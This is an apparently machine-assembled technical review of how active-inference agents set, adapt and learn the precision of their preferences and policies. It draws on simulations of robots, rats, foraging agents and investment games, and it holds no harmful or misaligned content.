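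In *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021) build a cap, ε, on the probability of being outside a safe region into the inference. They point out that prior beliefs can't directly encode a requirement such as staying in that region with a given probability. Their method first computes the forecast without the constraint. If the forecast puts a probability of more than ε outside the safe region, the method rescales the safe and unsafe parts so that exactly ε remains outside. For example, with a forecast of 3% damage and a cap of 1%, it shrinks the unsafe part to a third and slightly enlarges the safe part, which is equivalent to adding 1.12 nats to the log odds of safety. If the forecast already satisfies the cap, the correction is zero. The designer chooses ε, and the forecast then determines the strength of the preference for safety.

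In their simulations, the actual rate of violations was close to the rate they specified. That depends on a good forecast, because the constraint applies to the agent's beliefs and not to the world. Their version of free energy also gives no weight to information unless the designer adds a term for it. A cap alone gives the robot no reason to reduce a risk from 0.9% to 0.1%, so it makes sense to keep an ordinary λ on damage as well. The cap should also fit the length of the job, since a 1% risk on each of 100 trips gives a 63% chance of damage overall.

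### Preferences that depend on context

The right precisions can change with the situation. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, use the example of someone in a restaurant deciding whether to have dessert. Hunger favours the cake, a diet favours an apple, and the person's birthday may favour the cake again. They account for this with a hierarchical generative model, in which one state at a slow upper level provides the context for a sequence of faster states below. For instance, dining out lasts all evening, while reading the menu, calling the waiter and ordering each take minutes.

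The model has two parallel hierarchies. The control hierarchy determines how to reach goals, and each of its levels passes preferences to the level below. The motivational hierarchy determines which goals matter at the moment and sets the precision of those preferences. Pezzulo and colleagues write γ for this precision, but it weights preferences and so acts like λ. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, describes how the gap between the actual and ideal levels of a bodily variable such as glucose signals the current need.

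Suppose taste favours the cake by one unit and health favours the apple by one unit. With a λ of 3 for taste and 1 for health, the cake leads by 2 nats. If the diet context swaps the two precisions, the apple leads by 2 nats, although the person likes cake as much as before and knows just as well how to get it. An upper level can also change the goal itself from one step to the next. Torresan and colleagues use intermediate goals that change from step to step on a fixed schedule.

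Pezzulo and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain persistence and habits. Progress towards a goal makes success more likely, which raises the precision of the policies that lead there. This can make a task difficult to abandon, even if it was hard to start. If lower levels have too much precision, for example after overtraining, they stop responding to the levels above. The agent then continues an old routine even after the outcome has lost its value.

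Information can influence a choice even when the practical consequences are undesirable. They argue otherwise, on the grounds that adding epistemic and pragmatic value amounts to multiplying probabilities. But a large factor can make up for a small one, just as 0.3 nats of information made up for a higher risk of damage. Information loses all influence only when an outcome has zero probability under the preferences.

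The paper proposes an architecture but gives little direct evidence for it. Its one simulation is a game in which an agent has to hold out for a better offer. The game has a single level, and the simulation doesn't vary the precision of the agent's goals.

### Averaging over uncertain contexts

An agent is often unsure which context it is in, so it has to combine the preferences for several. Suppose the designer wants a λ of 80 on damage in a ward, where a collision could also hurt a patient, and 8 in an empty basement. The robot is 90% sure that it is in the basement. If it averages the log preferences, the effective λ is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 80 = 15.2. The shortcut's 3% risk then carries a penalty of 0.46 nats, and the robot refuses the shortcut. If it averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, the effective λ is 8.1, the penalty is 0.24 nats, and the robot accepts the shortcut.

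Averaging the logarithms is the same as averaging utilities over the contexts, as decision theory recommends. Averaging the probabilities lets the more lenient context dominate, because that context contributes nearly all the probability of damage. Both methods occur in current hierarchical models. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026) describes models in which a parent state supplies priors over the states and paths of a faster child level. In its fixed-point account, the parent passes down expected log probabilities, whereas the reference algorithm usually passes down an averaged distribution. A designer who passes preferences down a hierarchy should check which method the code uses.

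### Learning when to explore

An upper level can also change only the weight given to information, leaving the goals unchanged. *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference over a hierarchy* (Marković, Goschke and Kiebel, 2020) describes an agent that learns when seeking information is worthwhile.

Their task consists of segments of five trials. On each trial the agent picks one of four options and receives a red point, a blue point or nothing. It succeeds if it ends the segment with at least four points of one colour. The odds depend on which of six hidden contexts is active, and the context changes every five segments. The contexts form three pairs that each have a good and a bad version. The two versions differ only in the fourth option, which always yields a point in the good version and never does in the bad one. Another option yields a point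 80% of the time in both versions.

An agent that sticks with the 80% option succeeds in 74% of segments. Once it knows that the fourth option is good, it can succeed every time. But if it tries the fourth option in the bad version, it wastes a trial and then needs four points from four trials, which it gets 41% of the time. When both versions are equally likely, trying the fourth option once lowers the success rate for that segment from 74% to 70%. But it raises the rate over all five segments of a context to 84%, because the agent knows which version it is in for the other four.

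At the lower level, the agent plans sequences of five choices. Success has a utility of 1, and information has a weight of α = 1/λ. An agent with α = 1 values one nat of information as much as the difference between success and failure, so it tends to try the fourth option whenever it is in doubt. An agent with α = 0, which corresponds to an infinite λ, ignores information. Marković and colleagues keep the product γλ at 8 so that changing α doesn't alter how consistently the agent pursues points.

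The adaptive agent has an upper level that chooses between the two settings by expected free energy, with a utility of +2 for success and −2 for failure and a policy precision of 8. This level estimates the current context and how long it will last. It observes only whether each segment succeeded, and learns from this how well each setting works in each context.

Suppose curiosity raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in good contexts and lowers it by 10 in bad ones. If we ignore the upper level's own information gain, an agent certain that the context is good gives the curious setting a probability of 0.96. This probability falls to 0.93 at 90% certainty and 0.65 at 60%. The lower level uses it as its weight on information, so λ is 1.04, 1.08 and 1.5 in the three cases. If the agent is certain that the context is bad, the weight is 0.04 and λ is about 25. When the agent is unsure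 of the context, its weight therefore falls between 0.04 and 0.96.

Marković and colleagues ran 100 agents of each type for 200 segments and assessed their performance in the second half. As intended, the curious agent did best in good contexts and the agent without curiosity did best in bad ones. The adaptive agent matched the curious one in good contexts. In bad contexts it did slightly better than the curious agent but far worse than the one without curiosity, because many adaptive agents never learned to reduce the weight on information. The ten that reduced it most did nearly as well as the agent without curiosity.

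These agents expected a one-in-five chance that the context would change after any given segment. In a second simulation, the agents instead expected a change after roughly five segments. With this better forecast, 90 of the 100 adaptive agents lowered the weight on information below 0.5 in bad contexts, and on average they began to adjust it before seeing any evidence of the change. Half of the adaptive agents now succeeded in at least 80% of segments, and they made up about two-thirds of all the agents that reached this level. In bad contexts, though, the agent without curiosity remained ahead.

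The experiment is good evidence that an upper level can learn to adjust the balance, and that it needs a good model of when contexts change. It is weaker evidence that a designer needs such a level, because Marković and colleagues built the task so that neither extreme would work everywhere, told the agents that there were six contexts, and didn't include an agent with a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Such an agent might have gained some of the benefit without a hierarchy.

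### Reusable value profiles

An agent can use less computation than a full hierarchy requires by keeping a few sets of preferences and settings and mixing them according to its beliefs. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) calls each set a value profile, which contains outcome preferences, a prior over policies and a policy precision γ. The agent averages the log preferences, the log priors and γ across profiles, weighting each profile by the probability of the contexts that use it.

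Poschl tested the idea on simulated choices between two arms. In a volatile context, the better arm paid out 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and they swapped every 10 trials. In a stable context, the arms paid out 90% and 10% of the time and never swapped. The agent could also ask for a hint about which arm was better, and the hint was right 85% of the time. The volatile profile had a γ of 2 and a strong bias towards asking for hints, with a log weight of 3. The stable profile had a γ of 4 and a log weight of 0.5.

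Poschl then fitted three models to choices generated by the profile agent, in five runs of 400 trials. One had a constant γ, another lowered γ when the agent was unsure which arm was better, and the third had the two profiles. Poschl compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for models that predict more accurately and have fewer parameters.

| Model | AIC | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
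|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | 180.7 | 36% |
| γ that falls with uncertainty | 161.7 | 37% |
| Two value profiles | 72.8 | 67% |

The last column is calculated from the reported log-likelihoods on held-out trials, where guessing among the four actions would give 25%. (Those log-likelihoods imply an AIC of about 166 for the model with constant γ, not 180.7, but the gap between the models is still large.) Flexibility alone doesn't explain the profile model's win, because the simpler model did better on choices from an agent with constant γ, scoring 9.0 against 52.9.

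The fitted profile agent asked for hints on about 64% of trials in volatile contexts and 25% in stable ones. Both of its profiles had a γ of 5.0, and Poschl concludes that the adaptation came from the policy priors and that policy precision wasn't needed. The equal values only weakly support this conclusion, because the agent that generated the data had a γ of 2 in one profile and 4 in the other. The fit had little chance of detecting this difference, since the search considered only 1.0, 2.5 and 5.0, and both estimates ended up at the upper limit.

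Neither rival model could fit a bias towards hints, even a constant one, so some of the profile model's advantage may come from having such a bias at all rather than from changing it with the context. A profile can contain outcome preferences, but the profiles in this test differed only in γ and the bias. The study supports switching between sets of parameters, but it doesn't test whether an agent benefits from switching λ.

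Mixing also weakens the profiles when the context is hard to identify. In ten further simulations with only the volatile context, the volatile profile never had much more than 58% of the weight, even though it was the right one for all 200 trials. At 58%, the fitted log weight on hints is about 3.9, compared with 6.0 for the volatile profile alone.

### Competing bodily needs

Bodily needs are a natural example of changing priorities, because the most urgent need changes as the agent eats and drinks. Fixed preferences can handle some of this change, because a Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. The more neglected of two needs therefore gets more weight even if both have the same precision.

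An agent can also respond to an urgent need by sensing it more accurately. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that searches a 6 × 6 grid for food and water. Its body sensors share a fixed budget of sensory precision, here the probability that a sensor reports the true level. With equal shares, each sensor was right 65% of the time, and the agent survived 20% of its trials. When the most urgent need got 90% accuracy and the others 57%, survival rose to 41%. Giving the extra accuracy to the least urgent need was worse than sharing it equally. About half the benefit disappeared when the agent planned as if all its sensors were equally accurate, so the extra accuracy improved its plans as well as its beliefs.

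The same group's follow-up, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, compares this with raising the preference for whatever would relieve the need. In this version the agent can also die from lack of oxygen, which falls while it drinks. Hunger and thirst each have a level from 0 to 10, where 10 is full and 0 is fatal. The log preference for a water tile is 15 minus the agent's believed thirst level, and food works the same way with hunger. An agent that believes its hunger level is 8 and its thirst level is 3 has log preferences of 7 for food and 12 for water, which makes water about 150 times as probable as food.

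The researchers ran four versions of the agent on eleven layouts of the grid, with eight random seeds each, and measured how much of each 120-step episode the agent survived.

| Agent | Share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Fixed preferences, equal sensory precision | 0.56 |
| Reweighted preferences | 0.67 |
| Sensory precision directed to the most urgent need | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The average gain from reweighting alone is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.27. Reweighting raised survival by 0.36 on the five layouts where the original agent did worst and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. Giving the agent its true body levels left survival unchanged on every layout, so faulty perception didn't cause the loss. The loss also persisted when the researchers varied the extra penalty for ignoring a critical need across a hundredfold range. They suggested that reweighting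 commits the agent too strongly to one need, which helps when it is failing but hurts when it is already coping.

They noticed this split only after seeing the results, so they tested it on 72 new layouts that they had sorted by difficulty beforehand, and the split didn't recur.

| New layouts | Effect of reweighting on survival |
|---|---|
| 24 most difficult | −0.008 |
| 24 in the middle | +0.059 |
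| 24 easiest | +0.190 |

The overall gain was 0.080 (interval 0.046 to 0.118). This averages over agents with and without directed sensory precision, so it isn't exactly comparable with the earlier split. But the effect is in the opposite direction, and only six layouts now support the idea that reweighting harms agents that are already coping.

The agent plans only three steps ahead, which may explain why reweighting didn't help on the difficult layouts. If no three-step plan reaches water, a stronger preference for water doesn't change which plan ranks first. On 51 of the 72 difficult layouts, the original agent typically survived ten steps in the sorting runs, or 0.083 of the episode. A full supply of food or water lasts exactly ten steps, so the agent probably ran out of one before ever reaching it. Where layouts tied, the researchers ranked those with longer distances to food and water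 as more difficult.

Reweighting and directed sensory precision worked well together. On the original layouts, their separate gains of 0.11 and 0.27 added up to the combined gain of 0.38, and on the new layouts the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. Reweighting kept the most endangered need further from its fatal level, while directed sensory precision mainly made the agent's beliefs more exact.

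The higher survival with directed sensory precision doesn't mean that it is generally the better method. Oxygen recovers by itself on land and has no tile of its own, so the sensory budget could target it but the reweighting rule couldn't. Directed sensory precision also gave the agent more accurate readings of its most urgent need, while reweighting used the original sensors. But the more accurate readings may not have been essential. On six of the original layouts, survival still rose by 0.33 when the researchers left the sensors unchanged and redirected precision only in the agent's inference and planning.

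## Learning precision from experience

In the methods described so far, the designer sets every precision, either directly or through a rule for changing it. An agent can also learn from experience how precise its preferences or choices should be. Papers use similar language for three kinds of learning that change the agent in different ways.

| What the agent learns | What it learns from | What changes |
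|---|---|---|
| Policy precision (γ) | How well its policies or forecasts are doing | How consistently it takes the best-scoring policy |
| The whole preference distribution | Outcomes that it or an expert has observed | What it wants, and how sharply |
| Preference precision (λ) alone | Its record of success, with the utilities fixed | How much information it gives up for a better outcome |

### Updating policy precision

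The usual scheme treats γ as one more unknown to infer. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, a 2026 model of how the brain plans sequences of movements, uses a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate β as the prior for γ. This distribution covers only positive numbers and has a mean of 1/β. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write the update as

β′ = β + Σ(π − π₀)G, with γ = 1/β′.

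The sum runs over policies. π₀ is the probability of a policy based on γG alone, and π is its probability after the agent also considers how well the policy explains its observations. If the observations shift probability towards policies with low G, the sum is negative and γ rises, while a shift towards policies with high G lowers γ.

Suppose two policies have scores of 1 and 3, and β is 1. After repeated updates, γ settles at 1.19 if the observations favour the better policy by 3 nats, and at 0.45 if they favour the worse one by the same amount. The fall is larger than the rise because the agent already expected to follow the better policy.

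Sajid and colleagues write that this update lets the agent infer its trade-off between exploration and exploitation. This holds only for random exploration, because γ multiplies the goal and information terms equally. If λ is so high that the agent ignores a useful cue, a rise in γ makes it ignore the cue more consistently.

γ can still change which policy ranks first if the choice rule has a term that γ doesn't multiply, such as the habit term in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*. Suppose habit favours one policy by 1 nat and G favours another by 2. The agent follows G when γ is above 0.5 and habit when it is below. An agent that loses confidence may therefore fall back on routine instead of acting at random.

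Adjusting γ also cannot restore an agent's goals if the score no longer reflects them. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2021) shows that this can happen when the agent's approximate beliefs treat all hidden variables as independent. The agent then seeks certainty whether or not it prefers the outcome.

### A separate confidence for each partner

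*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) simulates how a learned γ affects an agent's behaviour in a repeated investment game with four partners. In each round the agent has 10 units and invests up to 5 of them with one partner. It ends the round with 10 units plus half its investment if the partner cooperates, and loses what it invested if the partner defects.

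The agent keeps a separate γ for each partner and adjusts it after every response by an amount proportional to ln(p/0.5), where p is the probability it had given to that response. With a gain of 1, a response it had given 95% probability adds 0.64 to its confidence, and one it had given 5% subtracts 2.30. This learning doesn't change the preferences' separate temperature, which corresponds to 1/λ.

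Over 30 random seeds, the learned precision followed how predictable a partner was and had little relation to the payoff the partner provided, with partial correlations of −0.66 with surprise and 0.09 with payoff. Shah and Pashea also ran a version that computed the same precision but didn't use it to choose. Using it lowered the entropy of the agent's choice among partners and plans by 0.77 nats. It also raised the total payoff from 1,967 to 2,003, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −9 to 84. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism makes an agent more decisive, but weak evidence that being more decisive increases the agent's payoff.

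In another test, an exploitative partner that was initially well disposed towards the agent turned hostile in round 31. Confidence from earlier rounds continued to influence the agent's choices because the agent could not infer that this confidence was out of date. Even so, it earned 58 units more than an agent without learned precision. One possible reason is that the hostile partner was easier to predict, since it defected 90% of the time, whereas before it had cooperated 70% of the time. Once the agent's beliefs reflected the change, its confidence could recover even though the partner had become worse.

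Giving each partner a separate γ can also change which partner the agent chooses, because the method multiplies each plan's distance from its partner's average score by that partner's γ. Suppose two partners have the same average, and the best plan is 2 nats above it with the first partner and 1.5 nats above it with the second. If γ is 1 for both, the first partner's plan scores higher. If γ is 1 for the first partner and 2 for the second, the second partner's plan scores higher, at 3 nats above the average compared with 2.

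### Tuning confidence by the rate at which errors fall

An agent could also set its confidence by how fast its errors are shrinking, as Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017) propose in *The feeling of grip*. It would compare the actual rate with the rate it has learned to expect. Suppose it expects its prediction error to fall by 1 unit a day, and the error goes from 10 to 8, then to 7 and then to 6.5. Its confidence should rise on the first day, stay level on the second and fall on the third, even though the error is then at its smallest.

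Kiverstein and colleagues connect this comparison with feelings. Faster progress than expected feels good and slower progress feels bad, and the bad feeling prompts a person to try something else. Their example is a beginner who joins an overly advanced swimming class, makes no progress, and moves to an easier one.

An agent can use its rate of improvement to tell pure noise from a difficult but learnable task, because both produce large errors but only the task's errors fall. Kiverstein and colleagues cite robots that seek out tasks on which they are improving and so progress from simple skills to harder ones. That work supports using progress to decide what to learn, but it didn't test using progress to set precision. The proposal is verbal, with no update equation or simulation, and it doesn't specify the period over which the agent should measure its progress. It also concerns confidence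 in policies, so it is a way of tuning γ, not λ.

Later papers call the signal "affective charge". *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had formalised the idea and tested it in a simulation, but that the brain mechanism remained unclear. *Born to act* (2025) suggests that the brain could use the same signal to evaluate plans over long periods.

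Shah and Pashea use the same name for a different signal, a charge that compares each forecast with a coin toss. If the agent predicts a partner correctly with 90% probability in every round, that partner keeps supplying evidence for high confidence, even though the errors stopped falling long ago. Under the original proposal, the partner would supply none. The 2026 version is explicit and easy to compute, but its results provide little evidence about whether the rate of improvement is a good guide to confidence.

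### Learning preferences by counting

An agent can learn the preferences themselves by keeping a count for each outcome and adding to it whenever that outcome occurs. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Its mean gives each outcome a probability equal to that outcome's share of the total count.

Suppose there are four outcomes, each with a starting count of 1, and the agent observes the first one 20 times. The counts are then 21, 1, 1 and 1, so the first outcome has a probability of 21/24 = 0.875 and is 21 times as probable as any other. A designer would get the same preference by choosing a utility of 1 for the first outcome, 0 for the rest, and λ = ln 21 ≈ 3.04, but here the agent learned it without anyone choosing the utilities or λ.

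The agent's choices affect what it observes, which creates feedback. The table assumes that the agent can bring about any of the four outcomes with certainty and that all four are equally informative.

| Times the agent has seen the first outcome | Its probability under the preferences | Its lead over each other outcome, in nats | Chance of choosing it next, γ = 1 | Chance of choosing it next, γ = 4 |
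|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.79 | 0.67 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 3.04 | 0.875 | above 0.999 |

At γ = 4, a single chance visit nearly fixes the agent's preferences. At γ = 1, early luck has a lasting influence, but the other outcomes continue to occur. Curiosity can interrupt the feedback only early on. After one visit, one bit of information compensates for giving up the familiar outcome, but after 20 visits the agent would need more than four bits.

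The precision of the preferences also depends on how the agent derives them from counts. If it averages log probabilities instead of probabilities, the same 20 observations give the first outcome a lead of 3.60 nats, as if it were 37 times as probable as any other. The agent can also draw a preference distribution at random from the Dirichlet distribution. When all counts are 1, for any given pair of outcomes, half of these draws make one at least three times as probable as the other. An agent whose initial preferences are equal on average can therefore still act on quite strong ones.

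### Learning rate and forgetting

A learning rate α sets how much each observation adds to the count. After the same 20 observations, the first outcome is 3 times as probable as any other at α = 0.1, 21 times at α = 1 and 101 times at α = 5. Larger starting counts reduce the effect of each observation. If each outcome starts with a count of 10, then 20 observations at α = 1 make the first only 3 times as probable as any other.

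A designer can also use large starting counts to make preferences change slowly with experience. Counts of 21, 1, 1 and 1 give the same initial preferences as 210, 10, 10 and 10. After 20 observations of the second outcome, the smaller set favours the first two outcomes equally, while the larger set still favours the first over the second by 7 to 1.

Without forgetting, counts only grow, and old preferences become harder to change. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) makes this point about beliefs learned with Dirichlet counts and mentions parameter decay as a remedy. The same arithmetic applies to preferences. Suppose each outcome starts with a count of 1, and at each step the agent keeps 90% of what it has accumulated since then and adds 1 for the new observation. Even if it sees the first outcome forever, that count levels off at 11, so the outcome never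 becomes more than 11 times as probable as another. If the agent then begins to see only the second outcome, the preference reverses after seven observations. Forgetting therefore limits how precise the agent's preferences can become, but it also allows them to change.

### From the frozen lake to grey walls

Sajid and colleagues demonstrated preference learning in a 3 × 3 grid representing a frozen lake. One tile has a Frisbee and another is a hole, and the agent can't leave either tile once it gets there. When the Frisbee and hole stayed in fixed places and the agent had preferences of +4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, it scored an average of 99.9 out of 100. With flat preferences that it could not change, it scored 50, because finding the hole was as informative as finding the Frisbee.

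The researchers then let the agent learn its preferences, with every count starting at 1. Some agents repeatedly fell into the hole and came to prefer it, and others came to prefer the Frisbee. When the agent learned about its surroundings and its preferences together, it explored at first but went straight to the hole after five episodes. The researchers count an agent as successful if it settles into consistent behaviour, so they don't regard this as a failure, though a designer who wanted the agent to reach the Frisbee would.

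*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extends the same approach to larger environments. Its method, Pepper, trains a neural network to predict the environment and then freezes it. The agent then acts for 50 episodes, updating its preference counts after each one. It learns preferences over either the states in its internal model or reward signals, which it treats like any other observation.

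In a larger FrozenLake, episodes lasted 50 steps and the researchers ran 10 seeds. They compared five levels of volatility:

- 0%: the map never changed.
- 25%: it changed every 40 steps.
- 50%: every 20 steps.
- 75%: every 10 steps.
- 100%: at every step.

They measured exploration by the Hausdorff distance between the agent's paths in different episodes. This is the largest gap between a position on one path and the nearest position on the other, so an agent that repeats its route has a low distance.

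For agents that learned preferences over states, exploration followed an inverted U as volatility increased. On a constant map, they developed precise preferences and stayed in a small area. They explored most at 50% volatility. At 100%, they explored less, and each went to one of two favourite locations, depending on where it started.

The rising half of the curve is hard to interpret because the agent always started in the same place on the constant map but somewhere new in each episode on the changing maps, which by itself makes the paths differ. An agent that didn't learn preferences also explored more as volatility rose. The starting rule is the same throughout the falling half, but the shape of that half depends on the volatility labels. Between "75%" and "100%", the map goes from changing every tenth step to changing every step, a much larger jump than between the other levels.

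In a further test with five agents, Sajid and colleagues removed old preferences after five episodes. The agents changed their preferences more easily, even on a constant map, and the inverted U became a slight linear trend.

Agents that learned preferences over rewards mostly came to prefer neutral tiles, because neutral tiles covered most of the map. In TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, agents came to prefer looking at the walls when the floor pattern kept changing. Those that started beside a wall stayed there. The researchers attribute this to counts for the walls accumulating quickly, a small number of possible states and a model that predicted the room well. The settings list only three agents for this environment, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

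The grey walls recall an old objection to the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. If an agent avoids surprise, why doesn't it sit in a dark room? Kiverstein and colleagues repeat the standard answer that animals also expect to be warm and fed, which they soon won't be in a dark room. An agent that learns all its preferences from what it sees has no such expectations to make it leave the wall.

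Sajid and colleagues warn that without a reward function, a designer has no clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where someone has to control the agent's behaviour, as in autonomous vehicles, unless the designer first establishes precise preferences under supervision. Two recent papers keep the preferences fixed. Waldeck's agent learns how its world works while its goals remain exponentiated rewards from the designer, and Torresan and colleagues leave learning preferences with Dirichlet counts to future research.

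### Learning preferences from experts

Demonstrations give the designer more control because the agent learns its preferences from an expert's experience instead of its own. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert. The network predicts what the expert would observe next, and the agent uses that prediction as its preference for its own next observation.

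Learning preferences from an expert's data helps when an agent must first move away from its goal to reach it. In the mountain-car problem, the car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. A fixed preference centred on the goal penalises backing up, but the agent can learn from the expert's data that it is the right next step. Torresan and colleagues set such intermediate goals by hand, whereas here the agent learns them from data.

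Shin and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems, averaging the results over 50 runs. They report that learned preferences worked better than a fixed preference for the goal, especially in the mountain-car problem, where the fixed preference led to little learning. But the text and the list of experimental settings number the versions differently, so it isn't clear which curves support that comparison. The comparison with other ways of learning from experts is clearer. The method outperformed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, on both problems used to compare them. It roughly matched direct imitation of the expert's actions on the mountain car and did worse on balancing a pole.

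The precision of preferences learned from an expert's demonstrations reflects how consistently the expert behaved, not how much each outcome matters. If the expert always walks on the left of a corridor out of habit, a robot trained on those demonstrations learns a precise preference for the left.

Experts also tend to know what the learner still has to find out. Suppose someone who knows where the food is demonstrates the T-maze 20 times, going straight to food in each arm ten times. If the rat starts with a count of 1 for each observation, it ends with 11 for food in each arm and 1 for each reading of the cue. Food is then worth 2.40 nats more than the cue. For a rat that plans one step ahead and doesn't know which arm has the food, entering an arm at random scores 1.10 nats better than reading the cue. The demonstrations have taught it to prefer food so strongly that it guesses instead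 of finding out where the food is. Demonstrations from someone who also has to read the cue would avoid this.

Shin and colleagues found that the epistemic term made no significant difference on their problems, and that leaving it out sped up early learning on the pole problem. This is weak evidence against curiosity in general, because they tested only simple problems and the term was unstable before the agent had learned its model.

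### Learning λ alone

A more cautious option is to fix the utilities and let the agent learn only λ. This keeps the designer's ranking of outcomes, as long as λ can't become negative. One way to learn λ is to treat the agent's past outcomes as samples from its preference distribution and choose the value that fits them best. The best fit is the λ at which the expected utility under that distribution equals the average utility of the past outcomes.

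With four outcomes, one of which has a utility of 1 and the others 0, an agent that succeeds 87.5% of the time learns λ = 3.04. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time learns λ = 0.69, and one that succeeds 25% of the time, which is chance level, learns λ = 0. The less often an agent succeeds, therefore, the more weight it gives to information, which is often reasonable. But an agent that has found a mediocre route will also grow more confident and stop looking for a better one.

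The same rule can be dangerous for outcomes the agent should avoid, because the more often they occur, the less weight the agent gives to avoiding them. The robot that took the loading ramp had a λ of 8 on damage and a 3% risk of damage on each trip. If it fits λ to a record in which 3% of trips end in damage, λ falls to ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48. The robot will then accept a damage risk of up to 8.6%, instead of 3.75%, for the same gain in deliveries.

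Judging λ by total reward avoids treating past outcomes as if they were wanted, but it requires a second learning process and enough episodes to compare settings. The hierarchical agent of Marković, Goschke and Kiebel compared two settings this way, both supplied by the designer. Estimating λ from outside is a separate problem, because an observer can use the agent's choices as well as its outcomes. For the robot, a simple safeguard is to keep the precision on damage fixed and let experience change only the precision on deliveries.

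## Recognising and correcting preferences that are too flat or too sharp

An agent keeps giving up reward for information it doesn't need if λ is too low, and misses information it does need if λ is too high. The value of λ alone isn't enough to identify either fault because, as Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out, the balance also depends on how uncertain the agent is about the world. Behaviour can also mislead, since an agent that seems aimless or stubborn may have reasonable preferences and a fault somewhere else. Changing λ would then hide the fault without repairing it.

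### Six sets of utilities

Schwartenbeck and colleagues varied the preferences of the rat that chooses between a safe arm and a risky arm. The safe arm has a small reward. The risky arm has a large reward half the time, but the rat has to learn those odds. The researchers averaged each agent's choices over 1,000 simulated experiments.

The table lists the utilities of the starting position, the small reward, the large reward and an empty risky arm, in that order. The middle column gives the safe arm's expected utility minus the risky arm's, in nats, when the risky arm's odds are even.

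| Utilities | Lead of the safe arm | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, −2 (reference) | 1 | Tries the risky arm early, then mostly takes the safe one |
| 0, 2, 4, 0 | 0 | Equally curious early, then takes the risky arm more often than the reference agent |
| 0, 2, 8, −2 | −1 | Risk-seeking |
| 0, 2, 4, −4 | 2 | Never takes the risky arm once it has learned the odds |
| 0, 4, 4, −2 | 3 | Never takes the risky arm at all |
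| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Seeks information early, then slowly becomes indifferent between both arms and staying put |

(For the agent that likes both rewards equally, the paper's text gives the last utility as 0 instead of −2. That would make the safe arm's lead 2, the same as for the agent in the row above, and the two should then start out alike. The −2 therefore fits the results better.)

Only the flat agent differs from the reference agent in scale alone, since its utilities are the reference utilities multiplied by zero. The others differ in the shape of their preferences, meaning the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Shape can matter more than overall sharpness. The agent that likes both rewards equally splits nearly all its preference probability between two outcomes, so its preference distribution has a higher entropy than the reference agent's (0.75 nats compared with 0.46).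 It explores less than the reference agent because the safe arm already provides everything it wants, whereas a designer who judged sharpness by entropy would expect it to explore more.

In the version with a cue, the risky arm's odds now stayed good throughout, and the researchers varied the cue's utility between −0.5 and +0.5. At +0.5, which makes a cue reading only 1.65 times as probable as the starting position, the agent began every trial at the cue however sure it was of the odds. At +0.25 it slowly stopped doing so. At 0 it went straight to the risky arm once it was sure enough, and at −0.5 it left the cue sooner but sometimes had to go back because it was still uncertain. A small utility on a source of information can therefore keep an agent visiting it after there is nothing left to learn, which looks like curiosity.

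### Changing the scale alone

*Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner comparison. Its agent explores 16 rooms, each a 4 × 4 grid with a colour and one rewarded location. The agent doesn't know which room it has entered or which colours and rewards go with which rooms, and it has four moves before it must leave. It has preferences only over reward and no reward, so changing the utility of reward changes only λ.

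One agent had a utility of 3 for reward, which makes reward about 20 times as probable as no reward. Another had a utility of 0.5, which makes it 1.65 times as probable. After 20 blocks of five rooms, the agent with the weaker preference had collected less reward but learned more about which colour belongs to which room.

The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The comparison used one agent per setting, so the difference could be due to chance. Neacsu and colleagues measured learning by how far the agent's beliefs moved from their starting point, but beliefs can also move far in the wrong direction, and their agents did sometimes confuse one room with another. An agent can also see a room's colour from any location, so wandering could teach it about colours only indirectly, by helping it work out which room it was in.

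### When curiosity doesn't end

Information gain normally shrinks as an agent learns, so flat preferences alone don't produce endless curiosity. Curiosity continues only if uncertainty keeps returning or the measure of information is wrong.

Suppose an agent can repeatedly choose between a safe option with a utility of 1 and a cue with a utility of 0 that shows which of two contexts holds. If the context never changes, the agent reads the cue at most once, even when λ is 0.01. If the context instead switches with a probability of 5% at every step, the agent's uncertainty rises to 0.199 nats one step after a reading, 0.314 after two steps and 0.459 after four, and eventually approaches 0.693. The agent reads the cue whenever its uncertainty exceeds λ.

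| λ | How often the agent reads the cue |
|---|---|
| Below 0.199 | At every step |
| 0.25 | Every second step |
| 0.45 | Every fourth step |
| 0.6 | Every ninth step |
| Above 0.693 | Never |

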